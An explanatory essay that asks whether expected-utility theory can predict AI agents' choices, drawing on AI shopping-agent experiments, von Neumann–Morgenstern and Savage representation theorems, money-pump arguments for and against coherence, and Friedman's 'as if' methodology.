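# Can expected-utility models predict what AI agents do if the agents do not reason that way?

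## Expected utility, and two ways to call an agent a maximiser

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. The agent gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each available act, and takes the act with the highest total. Philosophers mostly treat the theory as an account of how people should choose. Economists have also used it to forecast what people will choose, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a theory used that way can predict choices correctly even if it is wrong about the psychology behind them. Some writers on artificial intelligence hope to predict what a very capable system will do in the same way, by treating it as a maximiser of expected utility, whatever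 goes on inside it.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had three AI models from mid-2025 shop in a mock web shop for things like staplers and washing machines for "a typical person". Each page showed eight products. The researchers shuffled the products' positions, randomly altered their prices, ratings, review counts and badges, and recorded between 3,756 and 3,953 purchases per model. They then fitted a formula that gives every product a score. For Claude Sonnet 4, the score drops by 1.623 for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of price, rises by 4.913 for each star of rating, and rises by 1.224 if the product is in the top row. The formula's predicted chance that a product is bought is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all eight scores.

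An observer can use those numbers to make specific forecasts. If Claude Sonnet 4 buys a product 10% of the time, that share should rise to 15.4% when the product's rating improves by a tenth of a star. A seller whose product moves from the bottom row to the top could roughly double the price without losing sales.

The formula treats the model as a buyer that scores all eight listings on every attribute and compares the totals. It is far from obvious that the model does this. When the listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 still failed to choose the cheapest about 9% of the time. A buyer that followed expected utility theory literally would also have to consider whether the machine breaks in its second year, whether the courier loses it, and every combination of such possibilities. Schwarz, in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, calculates how much a robot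 would have to store if it had opinions about only 50 independent yes-or-no matters. These can turn out in 2^50 ways, about 1.1 quadrillion, and without further simplifying assumptions the robot needs a probability and a utility for each. No shopping agent does anything like that, but the formula's forecasts are still decent.

### The formula and its ingredients

The shop formula has utilities in it but no place for the buyer's uncertainty about how a product will turn out. The full theory adds that. Write *a* for an act and *s* for a state of the world, meaning anything outside the agent's control that affects the result. Then

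EU(a) = Σₛ Cr(s) × U(outcome of a in s)

where Cr(s) is the agent's credence in the state, its degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, and U is its utility function. (This version assumes that the choice of act is no evidence about which state obtains. Rival versions of the theory disagree about the cases where it is.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the formula with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The walker's credence in rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5 in any weather, getting wet has 0, and walking dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. If the utilities are instead 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking dry with free hands, the outcomes are still ranked in the same order. But taking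 the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker leaves it.

A ranking of outcomes is therefore not enough to predict choices under risk. The choices also depend on how far the middle outcome's utility lies between the worst and the best, which is halfway up for the first walker and a third of the way up for the second. The first walker takes the umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not, and the second only when its probability is above two thirds. Someone who recorded the forecast on the days each walker took the umbrella could work backwards to the utilities. Only the relative distances between utilities matter, since multiplying all the utilities by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, changes no choice.

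Bentham and Mill used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness, but contemporary decision theorists usually mean a measure of preference, so giving A a higher utility than B just records that the agent prefers A to B. These preferences need not be selfish. A person who would rather give money to charity than spend it on dinners also has a utility function.

That makes the meaning of "preference" important, and the word has two meanings that matter for machines. A preference can be a disposition to choose, such as taking A when offered A and B. It can also be a mental state, something like wanting, that normally causes and explains such choices. Claude Sonnet 4 clearly has a dispositional preference for products in the top row. When Allouah and colleagues told the models to disregard position, the position effects for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 did not change significantly. The shop data cannot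 settle whether Claude Sonnet 4 also wants top-row products in some further sense. The idea that economics needs only choices is called revealed preference, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* lists recent defences of it, at least for empirical economics. From here on, "preference" means the disposition to choose unless otherwise noted.

### The axioms, and what they prove

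The usual argument that an agent's choices would fit the formula starts from conditions on preferences that seem to require much less than maximising anything. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern stated the classic set of these conditions, or axioms, in 1944. Their axioms concern lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. A sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome.

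- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Shown any two staplers, the buyer would pick one or happily let a coin decide.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C. A buyer who takes the red stapler over the blue and the blue over the green also takes the red over the green.
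- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and some other gamble between them is worse. A buyer who ranks a new camera above a used one, and a used one above none, will order the new one from a courier who loses one parcel in a million, but not from a courier who loses nearly all of them.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was. Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a one-in-ten chance of tea to a one-in-ten chance of coffee, if the other nine tickets in both raffles win nothing.

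People dispute these axioms. Many philosophers, for instance, deny that rationality requires completeness, because an agent may have no view about how some pairs of options compare. Others argue that an agent who breaks the axioms is open to a money pump, which is a series of trades that the agent finds acceptable one by one but that together leave it with a sure loss.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function *u* on outcomes such that the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when

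Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω)

where ω ranges over the outcomes and L(ω) is the probability that L gives to ω. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with the umbrella. A result of this type is a representation theorem. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, glosses it in the usual way: such an agent behaves as if it were maximising the expectation of a utility function.

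In this version the probabilities come with the lotteries, so the theorem yields utilities but not credences. Leonard Savage later showed how to derive both from preferences alone. He defined an agent as considering rain more likely than snow if it would rather receive a prize if it rains than the same prize if it snows. From enough such preferences, he derived a single probability function. To do this, he had to assume preferences over a very rich set of acts, including, for every outcome, an act that produces it in every possible state. If universal bliss is an outcome, there must be an act that secures it even in states where a meteor wipes out the human race. No real agent faces such choices, so anyone applying Savage's theorem to an AI system would have to guess what the system would do in many of the cases the theorem requires.

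The proofs start from an agent's choices and establish that a suitable pair of functions exists, but not that the agent contains them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the name Reality Condition for the further claim that whoever can be represented as having such credences and utilities really has them. Several philosophers reject this claim, and one of their reasons is that other representations fit the same choices. Suppose the umbrella walker stored the square of each credence, 0.36 for rain and 0.16 for no rain, and took square roots before weighting the outcomes. Every choice would be the same, so the choices do not favour the standard description over this one. Yet the stored numbers are not probabilities, because they do not add up to 1, and weighting the outcomes by them directly would give different totals.

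Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, points out that nothing in a representation theorem indicates that the probability function built from preferences must match the agent's degrees of belief. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, go further and argue that the theorems cannot supply the foundations of decision theory. A defender can reply by stipulating that having certain credences and utilities just is having the corresponding preferences. This guarantees the match, but attributing credences and utilities to an agent then makes no claim about what happens inside it.

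### Explicit and as-if maximisers

"This agent maximises expected utility" can mean two things. An explicit maximiser represents probabilities and utilities internally, computes the expected utility of each act and picks the act with the highest. An as-if maximiser makes the same choices as an explicit maximiser would, by whatever process. Every explicit maximiser that computes correctly is also an as-if maximiser, but an as-if maximiser might run on habit, a lookup table or learned associations. The best-known example from economics is Milton Friedman's expert billiard player, who shoots as if he had solved the equations of motion.

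Schwarz thinks the as-if reading is the right reading of the theory anyway. The rule to maximise expected utility determines which acts an agent should choose given its beliefs and desires, but not how the agent makes that choice. He adds that a good maximiser would often avoid the calculation. Suppose an agent can turn left, turn right, or first stop to compute the expected utility of each turn and then take the better one. If computing takes time or effort, one of the two turns will generally have a higher expected utility than stopping to compute. Similarly, brushing one's teeth out of habit takes little effort, and most mornings it is also the best available act.

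This helps only where a process that takes little computation happens to pick the right act. In an example from Schwarz, where no such process exists, someone offers £100 for the prime factors of 82,717, with ten seconds to answer. Anyone could say "181 and 457" and win the money, but hardly anybody will. An agent that always chose as the formula requires would have to give the right answer, however it got there. So the as-if claim is weaker than the explicit one but still constrains behaviour, and a real agent will at best satisfy it approximately and in some range of situations. The shop formula allows for this with a random term in each product's score, which covers mistakes like GPT-4.1's missed bargains.

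For AI, the clearest statement that the difference can be set aside comes from the philosopher Adam Bales, writing in *Philosophical Studies* in 2023. Bales distinguishes the claim that advanced AI will have explicit credence and utility functions and calculate with them from the claim that it will act as if it did. For the purpose of predicting such systems, he writes, it does not matter which is true, and he goes on to discuss the weaker one. (He makes the remark while setting up an argument that advanced AI will be an as-if maximiser, which he then rejects on other grounds.)

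Taken strictly, the remark is hard to deny. If two agents would choose alike in every possible situation, then any forecast that is right about one is right about the other. But observers see an agent's choices in only some situations, and they have to assume that the pattern continues in the rest. Whether that assumption is safe might well depend on what produces the pattern.

### What a prediction can mean

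How much this matters depends on what the model is for. The least demanding use is fitting past behaviour. Allouah and colleagues report a pseudo R-squared between 0.42 and 0.51 for their three models, on a scale where 0 means no improvement on a baseline and 1 means a perfect fit. The mechanism is irrelevant for this purpose, because the score summarises the recorded purchases and would be the same however those purchases were decided.

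Forecasting new choices in familiar conditions requires more, because the pattern has to persist. It often does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the pairwise choices of seven language models, and these predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy on average. The researchers in the shop experiment ran it twice with the same prompt, in early August and late September 2025. The weights for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 hardly changed, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row grew noticeably stronger. For this kind of forecast, the mechanism matters only in that it must stay the same, which an observer can check by repeating the test.

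The third job is to forecast what happens after the conditions, or the agent itself, have changed, and a model that fits the existing data well can still do this poorly. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave AI shoppers pairs of matched products and varied the sales wording, for example by adding to one product a sentence about how many customers had chosen it. At equal prices, six of these cues each led the shoppers to choose the favoured product at least 95% of the time, so a model fitted to equal-price data would have treated the cues as about equally strong. The researchers then raised the favoured product's price until the shoppers chose it only half the time. This took a premium of 1.6% for the weakest of the six cues and 21.4% for the strongest. The researchers interpret each premium as a threshold for a given prompt, not as a standing preference of the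 model.

New instructions can also change the weights. When Allouah and colleagues told their shopping agents to ignore position and put price first, the price weight went from −1.740 to −5.644 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from −1.586 to −9.243 for GPT-4.1. The direction of the change was easy to guess, but no one could have predicted from the old weights how large it would be, or that it would be so much larger for GPT-4.1. A model update can also change the agent while the shop stays the same. During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The bias against the top row became a bias for it, and the best-selling toilet paper changed from Cottonelle to Angel Soft, although the products on sale were the same.

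An observer could refit the formula after every change, but only after seeing the new behaviour, and in the cases that worry people about advanced AI, they want to know that behaviour beforehand. Levine gives the example of a thermostat that keeps a room warm by turning on the heater whenever the temperature drops. If its output is wired to an air conditioner instead, it will chill the room, since every drop in temperature makes it call for more cooling. An agent that kept the room warm through such rewirings would need some model of which device does what. While the heater is connected, "acts as if it wanted the room at 20 degrees" fits the thermostat and the agent equally well, so the description can't distinguish which of them would keep the room warm after a rewiring.

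In one respect this favours Bales, because the two devices do behave differently when the wiring changes. Levine reports a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that do nearly as well as possible across a wide enough range of changes to their environment. Under certain assumptions, an observer who knows such an agent's utility function can recover an approximate causal model of the environment from its choices, though the theorem leaves open how, or whether, the agent represents that model internally. Someone has to try the rewirings to get this evidence. If only the heater has ever been connected, the temperature record fits both devices, and an observer would have to look inside the device to tell which one it is.

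## The argument that incoherent agents can be exploited

Writers who expect advanced AI to act as if it maximised expected utility often argue that an agent whose preferences break the axioms will accept trades that leave it with a sure loss, and that a very capable agent would not put up with this. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of advanced AI, developed it in essays of 2015 and 2019. Bales breaks it into three premises:

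- Exploitability: for each axiom, an agent that violates it will accept some series of trades that leads to a guaranteed loss.
- Avoidance: advanced AI will not be open to exploitation of this kind.
- Informativeness: knowing that an AI acts as if it maximised expected utility helps people to predict what it will do.

If Exploitability and Avoidance are true, advanced AI will satisfy the axioms, and by the representation theorem it will act as if it maximised expected utility. The argument also needs Informativeness because that conclusion would be of little use if it ruled nothing out. Bales rejects all three. Avoidance depends on how people build and train AI systems, and Informativeness depends on which utility functions one allows, but anyone can test Exploitability by reasoning alone.

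The premise that incoherent agents can be exploited does not refer to their internal workings. If it held without exception, any agent that avoided sure losses would satisfy the expected-utility axioms, however it made its decisions.

### A money pump, trade by trade

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson imagines a professor in 1955 whose dean has offered her a full professorship at $5,000. She could instead be an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. She prefers full to associate because the extra prestige is worth more to her than $500, and she prefers associate to assistant for the same reason. But $1,000 is too much to give up, so she prefers assistant to full. Her preferences form a cycle, and the dean charges $20 per swap.

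| Swap | Why she accepts | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|
| Full for assistant | $1,000 more salary | $20 |
| Assistant for associate | More prestige for $500 less | $40 |
| Associate for full | More prestige for $500 less | $60 |

She now has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the same trades. He never lied to her, and in each trade she preferred what she got to what she gave up.

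The example assumes that if the professor prefers one contract to another, she will pay at least a small amount to switch. Otherwise she could have circular preferences without losing any money. It also assumes that she treats every swap as if it were her last choice, which Gustafsson calls myopic choice. He doesn't find this version of the argument very convincing, because if the dean knows what he will offer next and the professor does not, she may be losing money because of her ignorance rather than her preferences. A fair test has to show that she would lose money even if she knew the whole series of offers in advance.

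### What looking ahead changes

Suppose the dean announces that he will make those three offers and then end the meeting. The professor can now use backward induction, which means working out what she would do at the last choice and reasoning back from there. At the third offer she would take the full professorship back. So accepting the second offer would leave her with the full professorship and $60 down, while refusing it would leave her an assistant professor who is $20 down. She prefers that, so she would refuse. This means that accepting the first offer gets her the assistant professorship for $20. She accepts it, turns down the next offer and leaves with a contract she likes better than the one she brought. (This assumes that the $20 payments are too small to change how she ranks the contracts.)

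Gustafsson then changes the order of the offers to catch people who reason this way, in what he calls the Upfront Money Pump. The dean starts by offering to end the meeting if the professor pays him $20. If she refuses, he will offer to exchange her full professorship for the associate one, at no charge, and then leave. If she refuses that too, he will offer to exchange it for the assistant one. She reasons that she would accept the last offer, so she would accept the one before it to avoid ending up as an assistant professor. If she doesn't pay now, then, she will end up an associate professor. She would rather be a full professor with $20 less, so she pays, even though she could have kept the full professorship without paying by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson describes a longer version in which the victim pays over a million dollars.

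A myopic professor would do better here. She would see no point in paying $20 for a contract she already has, would decline the associate professorship, and would take the assistant professorship for free. A professor can avoid both traps by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and then sticking to that plan, which philosophers call resolute choice.

| How the professor chooses | Three swaps at $20 each | $20 to end the meeting, then two free swaps |
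|---|---|---|
| Treats each offer as the last | Pays $60, is a full professor | Pays nothing, is an assistant professor |
| Works back from the last offer | Pays $20, is an assistant professor | Pays $20, is a full professor |
| Plans to refuse everything and does | Pays nothing, is a full professor | Pays nothing, is a full professor |

Only two of these six results are guaranteed losses, the $60 and the $20 that buys nothing. Yet all three professors would give identical answers if asked to compare the contracts two at a time. This is no problem for Gustafsson, because he is asking what rationality requires, and he holds that preferences are irrational if they lead to a sure loss in even one possible situation. But someone who wants to predict the professor's behaviour needs to know which situations will cost her money, and that can't be predicted from her preferences among the contracts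 alone.

### Indifference and risk

An agent can break transitivity without having a cycle of strict preferences. In another of Gustafsson's examples, a coffee drinker with a sweet tooth can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three. He is indifferent within the first two pairs and prefers three lumps to one. Small charges can turn this into a cycle. If one lump is free, two cost a penny and three cost two pence, he prefers one lump to two and two to three, because each pair tastes the same to him and the smaller amount is cheaper. If the sweeter taste is worth more than two pence to him, he also prefers three to one. The Upfront Money Pump then works on him as well.

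The argument for independence is slightly more complicated. Gustafsson considers someone who prefers $1 million for sure to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. These preferences violate the axiom because the second pair of options is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of getting nothing mixed into both.

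To see how she could lose money, suppose she holds a ticket that gives her the one-in-three chance. A die is rolled first, and a five or six makes the ticket worthless. On any other number, a coin flip decides whether it pays $3 million. An exploiter offers to go away for $100. If she refuses, he will wait for the die roll and offer her $1 million for the ticket if it can still win. She knows she would accept, because she prefers a sure $1 million to a coin flip for $3 million. Refusing therefore gives her a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which she likes less than paying $100 and keeping the ticket. So she pays to stop herself from selling the ticket later, although she could have kept it for free by turning down both offers. If she didn't look ahead, or if she trusted herself to turn down the $1 million, she would keep her $100.

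Some people might want to build an AI that breaks this axiom. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes training systems with absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts however much good they would do. Such a system treats very small risks of breaking a constraint as zero, since otherwise it could hardly do anything. In his example, Ronnie must not kill but has no duty to save lives. He is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is up, firing would kill her, but many other people will die if he doesn't fire. If an empty chamber is up, firing would only frighten her. Either way, he should not fire. But if his rule treats a 1% risk of killing as zero and he doesn't know which chamber is up, he should fire, because doing so might save many people. Barrington argues that such a system would not behave irrationally and would face no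 pressure from its environment to drop its constraints.

Without the rounding, Ronnie would accept any cost to avoid the slightest risk of killing, and he would break continuity instead.

### Continuity and the fixed penny

Bales rejects Exploitability because he finds that nobody has produced an exploitation argument for the continuity axiom. He accepts that there are such arguments for the other three axioms.

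The nearest thing to one goes as follows. Take an agent that ranks A above B and B above C, and that always takes B over a gamble between A and C, however unlikely C is. In Gustafsson's example, A is having two candy bars, B is having one, and C is sudden death. Presumably A minus a penny is still better than B. Then, for every probability *p* strictly between 0 and 1,

A minus a penny ≻ B ≻ *p*A + (1 − *p*)C

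where ≻ means "is preferred to". So if the agent holds any such gamble, it will pay a penny to have A for certain. It pays the penny to get rid of a 10% risk of C, and it would pay the same penny to get rid of a 1% risk, or a 0.1% risk, or one in a billion.

Bales calls this quasi-exploitability. The agent keeps paying the same price for a benefit that shrinks towards nothing, but it never suffers a guaranteed loss, because every penny removes some risk. Gustafsson likewise calls his argument for continuity only "almost" a money-pump argument. It needs an extra principle, roughly that a rational agent will not pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in the odds. He grants that this principle may be less plausible than the one that rules out sure losses.

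Bales doubts that advanced AI will also avoid quasi-exploitation. He imagines an AI that cares about suffering in proportion to the number of sufferers, and so treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It might well pay something to avoid any chance of that. This wouldn't make the AI easy to cheat. If a swindler promised it infinite value for £100, it would have to consider whether this was the best use of £100 in the pursuit of infinite value, and it probably wouldn't be, since the swindler may be lying.

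Bales mentions two ways to proceed without the missing argument. One is to use formal models of agents that don't satisfy continuity, though these constrain behaviour less. The other is to keep continuity as a simplifying assumption. That seems harmless for predicting which stapler a shopping agent buys. It is riskier for an AI with an absolute constraint, because a forecaster who assumes continuity will predict that the AI accepts a small enough risk of breaking it in exchange for a benefit.

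### What the cited theorems prove

Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works, at least for his purposes. The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks that it fails and that the whole argument fails with it. Writers on AI risk often claim that there are theorems showing that an agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. A dominated strategy is worse than some available alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in none. In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), Thornley examines the theorems that people cite and finds that none of them shows this.

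The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey derive a utility function from axioms, without using dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that someone can sell an agent a set of bets that guarantees it a loss if its credences break the laws of probability or it updates them in the wrong way. But this restricts the agent's credences, not its preferences. Cox's theorem is also about degrees of belief, and it doesn't involve losses. The complete class theorem comes closest to supporting the argument. It shows that a policy for acting on observations avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every circumstance a nonzero probability, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. In 2007, Omohundro tried to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities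 alone, but according to Thornley he overlooked both completeness and continuity.

In the comments on Thornley's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that every theorem has assumptions, and he offered a small coherence theorem. Suppose a function gives the price an agent would pay to move from any possible world to any other, and no round trip has a positive total price. Then an agent that would pay to go from world 1 to world 2, and from 2 to 3, would have to receive money to go from 3 back to 1. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it rules out only cycles. It also assumes completeness, since the function gives a price for every pair of worlds. They agreed on the mathematics but disagreed about how serious the mistake was. Shah thinks nobody should expect an English summary of a theorem to list all its conditions, and he already held that the case for AI risk needs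 a separate argument that the AI will have goals at all. Another commenter thought that coherence arguments "still apply quite strongly" to agents with incomplete preferences, especially once the model includes trades over time.

Even an agent that satisfies all of Savage's axioms can be indifferent between an act and a clearly better one, according to a proof that Shuo Li developed with Jingni Yang and reports in *Savage's axioms make dominated acts EU maxima* (2026). In a simplified case, a lottery is certain to draw some positive whole number, but each particular number has probability zero. (Savage's framework permits such probabilities, but most of probability theory excludes them.) One act pays $1 whatever happens. Another pays $1 plus 1/*n* dollars if the number is *n*, so it pays more in every case. But the chance of drawing a number up to a million is zero, so the expected bonus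 is less than a millionth of a dollar. Repeating the argument with larger numbers makes this limit as small as we like, so the expected bonus is zero. If utility is proportional to money, the agent is therefore indifferent between the two acts.

Li's post presents this as a failure that comes before any money pump. It leaves open whether anyone could exploit the failure, though elsewhere Li claims that a simple Dutch book is available. The abstract of *Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026) lists several ways to block the construction, such as adopting the usual rule for adding up infinitely many probabilities or restricting which acts the theory covers. Acts with finitely many outcomes are also unaffected. The result is therefore unlikely to matter for any machine anyone builds, but inferring the absence of dominated choices from Savage's axioms still requires a further assumption.

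### An egg, an album and a refused offer

Completeness requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent that has to choose will pick one, but Thornley argues that this doesn't make its preferences complete, because there are two ways to lack a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will always take the first pot if you add a dollar to it. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still have none if you add a dollar to the egg. This second case is a preferential gap, which violates completeness. It can show up in an agent's choices, because slightly improving one option doesn't make the agent always choose it.

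Suppose an agent with this gap owns the egg. An exploiter offers to swap it for the album, and then to give the egg back in return for the album and a dollar. The agent has no preference against either trade, so it might make both and end up with its own egg and a dollar less. But it might also refuse, since its preferences don't require it to make either trade. Thornley suggests a policy that removes the chance of a loss, under which the agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After trading the egg for the album, an agent following this policy will not take the egg minus a dollar. It keeps the album, which it doesn't consider worse than the egg.

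Thornley proves that the policy can't force the agent to act against its own preferences, assuming that the agent knows what offers are coming, can use backward induction, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy would force it to act against a preference if B is worse than A, so that the policy rules out B, and C is worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C is also worse than A. An agent that looked ahead would have seen that both remaining options were worse than A, and it would have taken A.

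Gustafsson had already designed a pump in which an agent with a preferential gap has to lose, if it is cautious. In a version with the egg and the album, the exploiter makes up to four offers to the owner of the egg:

- pay $1 and he leaves;
- pay $2 and he leaves;
- swap the egg for the album, and he leaves;
- swap the egg for the album and pay $1 as well.

At the last offer, the agent might keep the egg or pay the dollar for the album, because it has no preference between the two. It would therefore take the album at the third offer, when it is free, to avoid the risk of paying for it later. The second offer is then a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album. The agent has no preference here either, so it might pay the $2. To avoid that risk, it pays $1 at the start. It could have kept the egg without paying anything by refusing all four offers.

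An agent that uses Thornley's policy can safely refuse the first offer because it faces no such risks. If it has refused the free album, it won't pay for the album later, and if it has refused to pay $1, it won't pay $2. Gustafsson's pump relies on a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, under which the options that are rational at a given point depend only on what can still happen from there. Thornley's policy violates this principle because the agent's choice now depends on what it turned down before.

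### Memory and what an agent does with it

*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that separability amounts to assuming that agents have no memory. Its example is someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. If she knows that somebody is trying to pump her for money, she can refuse to trade. One commenter replied that the memoryless setting is only a toy problem, and that whether to model an agent as having a consistent ranking depends on how it tries to achieve things in the world. Another objected that an agent that cares about whole courses of events can also be trying to achieve things, and that money pumps show much less about such an agent. Similarly, an answer to *A confusion about preference orderings*, another LessWrong post, says that the pump assumes the agent cares about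 which state it is in at a given time. If the professor enjoys changing contracts, that enjoyment may be worth the $60 she pays, though with enough freedom in deciding what an agent cares about, one can find a utility function for any behaviour.

In a reply to Thornley, Gustafsson denies that his argument has anything to do with poor memory. He says the agent may remember its earlier options perfectly well, but this gives it no reason to refuse the egg minus a dollar, because the free egg is gone and what is still available is no better. He adds that avoiding money pumps can't by itself be a reason to adopt the policy, since the agent could also avoid them by having complete preferences.

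Gustafsson may be right about what is rational, but some capable AI systems might follow such a policy anyway, and that would matter for predicting what they do. They would be irrational by his standards, but nobody could use their preferential gaps to pump money out of them, and they would not act as if they maximised expected utility. A developer could program the policy in directly. Training that penalises losses might also produce it, just as it might produce complete preferences.

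Cyclic preferences are harder to protect from exploitation. The professor who refuses every offer in the Upfront Money Pump has to turn down the assistant professorship at the end, even though she prefers it at that moment. Gustafsson thinks it irrational to act against one's overall preference, and if she changes her preferences to match the plan, he takes that as a concession that the old ones were at fault. His arguments against cycles and against plain reversals like the ticket holder's also don't depend on completeness, but his arguments for full transitivity, and for independence in the form that the representation theorem needs, do. So without completeness, money-pump arguments might still rule out the most blatant inconsistencies, but they don't establish all the conditions needed to represent an agent's preferences with a utility function.

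How an agent chooses between two options when it prefers neither also matters. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, once described an agent that will not trade anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy, and he saw no way to exploit it. Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?*, he changed his mind and wrote that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy. Thornley replied in the comments that this follows only if the agent uses a "myopic veto rule". Such an agent has several utility functions and refuses a trade if it lowers the score on any of them. Suppose it has mushroom pizza and could swap it for anchovy, then swap the anchovy for mushroom plus a dollar. One of its utility functions ranks anchovy lower, so it refuses the first swap and never gets the dollar. An agent with the same preferences that looked ahead could make both swaps and get the dollar.

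These differences all show up in behaviour eventually, so they don't contradict Bales's remark that only behaviour matters for prediction. But they are easy to miss. Suppose an agent has just given up the egg for the album and now refuses the egg minus a dollar. It might be indifferent between the egg and the album, in which case it prefers the album to the egg minus a dollar and will always choose it. Or it might have a preferential gap and follow Thornley's policy. To find out, an observer has to offer the album and the egg minus a dollar to an agent that has not turned anything down yet. An indifferent agent will take the album every time, but one with a preferential gap might not.

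If the agent is software, the observer could also check what records it keeps. Thornley's policy requires only that past refusals affect present choices, so a stored list of rejected offers would be enough, as would a transcript that a language model rereads before each step. If someone deletes the transcript between sessions, the model might accept a trade that it had previously refused because of an offer it rejected earlier.

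In the AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth says that nobody can extract money from an ideal financial market, yet such a market is not an expected-utility maximiser. His explanation is that the coherence theorems implicitly assume that preferences are not path-dependent, meaning that they do not depend on how the system reached its current state.

In an exchange with Shah, he nevertheless argues that coherence results have real content once someone specifies what counts as a resource and an outcome, which he says is often easy. His example is the bacterium *E. coli* swimming in search of food. Its resources are limited, so a coherence theorem should have consequences for how it uses them. If it behaved otherwise, that would reveal something about the bacterium or the pressures that shaped it. Shah agrees that the theorems can be informative about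 a particular system like this, but he objects to using them to draw conclusions about an AI known only to be intelligent.

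## Models that predict well with a false account of the mechanism

People who model a foraging bacterium as a utility maximiser do not think it calculates utilities. In 1948, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage took a similar view of people. *Friedman's Risky Methodology* (Starmer, 2004) recounts how they tried to explain why the same person might buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Both usually cost more than they pay out on average, so buying insurance suggests a dislike of risk and buying a lottery ticket suggests a taste for it. Friedman and Savage showed that one utility function could account for both choices if each extra dollar added less utility than the last over some ranges of wealth and more over others.

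Friedman and Savage expected readers to object that nobody consults a utility curve before buying a lottery ticket. They answered that people behave "as if they calculated and compared expected utilities", and that this can be true even if nobody calculates anything. In their view, the model only has to predict the relevant decisions accurately enough.

### The expert billiard player

They illustrated this with an expert billiard player. An observer can make excellent predictions of his shots by assuming that he estimates every angle perfectly by eye, knows the equations of motion, solves them instantly and hits the ball accordingly, even though he does none of this. If asked how he chooses a shot, he may say that he just figures it out.

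In a 1953 essay, Friedman argued more generally that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts the things it is meant to explain, not by how realistic its assumptions are. A heavy ball dropped from a roof falls as if it were in a vacuum, although the air presses on it at about 15 pounds per square inch. A tree's leaves are arranged as if each one had worked out where it would get the most sunlight. Firms set prices as if their managers knew all the relevant costs and demand curves and had calculated the most profitable price.

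Friedman argues that a useful theory has to leave most things out, since a complete theory of the wheat market would include even the colour of the farmers' eyes. He says the only way to find out which omissions matter is to check the predictions. For example, the formula for a body falling in a vacuum leaves out air pressure. The actual pressure, about fifteen pounds per square inch, is close enough to zero for a heavy ball but not for a feather, and people learn this by dropping them.

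Friedman also assumes that something the model leaves out, such as practice or competition, has already brought the behaviour close to the optimum. The equations predict an expert billiard player's shots because he would not be an expert if his shots were not close to the optimal ones. Firms that stray too far from the most profitable policy lose money and eventually close. Leaves grow more densely where there is more sun. Without evidence that a billiard player is skilled, we have no reason to predict his shots by solving equations.

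So the as-if claim does depend on a mechanism, though not the one it describes. It is also unclear how close to the optimum such mechanisms bring anyone. A firm can survive by being slightly better than its rivals, and a player can win his club's tournament every year and still hit every long shot too hard. The economist Gary Becker thought the survival argument showed only that an irrational firm's decisions are limited by its budget, not that surviving firms act as if they maximised profits.

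For an AI system, training plays the role of practice. It gives an observer some reason to expect nearly optimal behaviour, but only by the standard that the training rewarded and on the kinds of problems that it included. (Two systems that training has made alike can also come apart once conditions change.)

### Which part of the story has to be true

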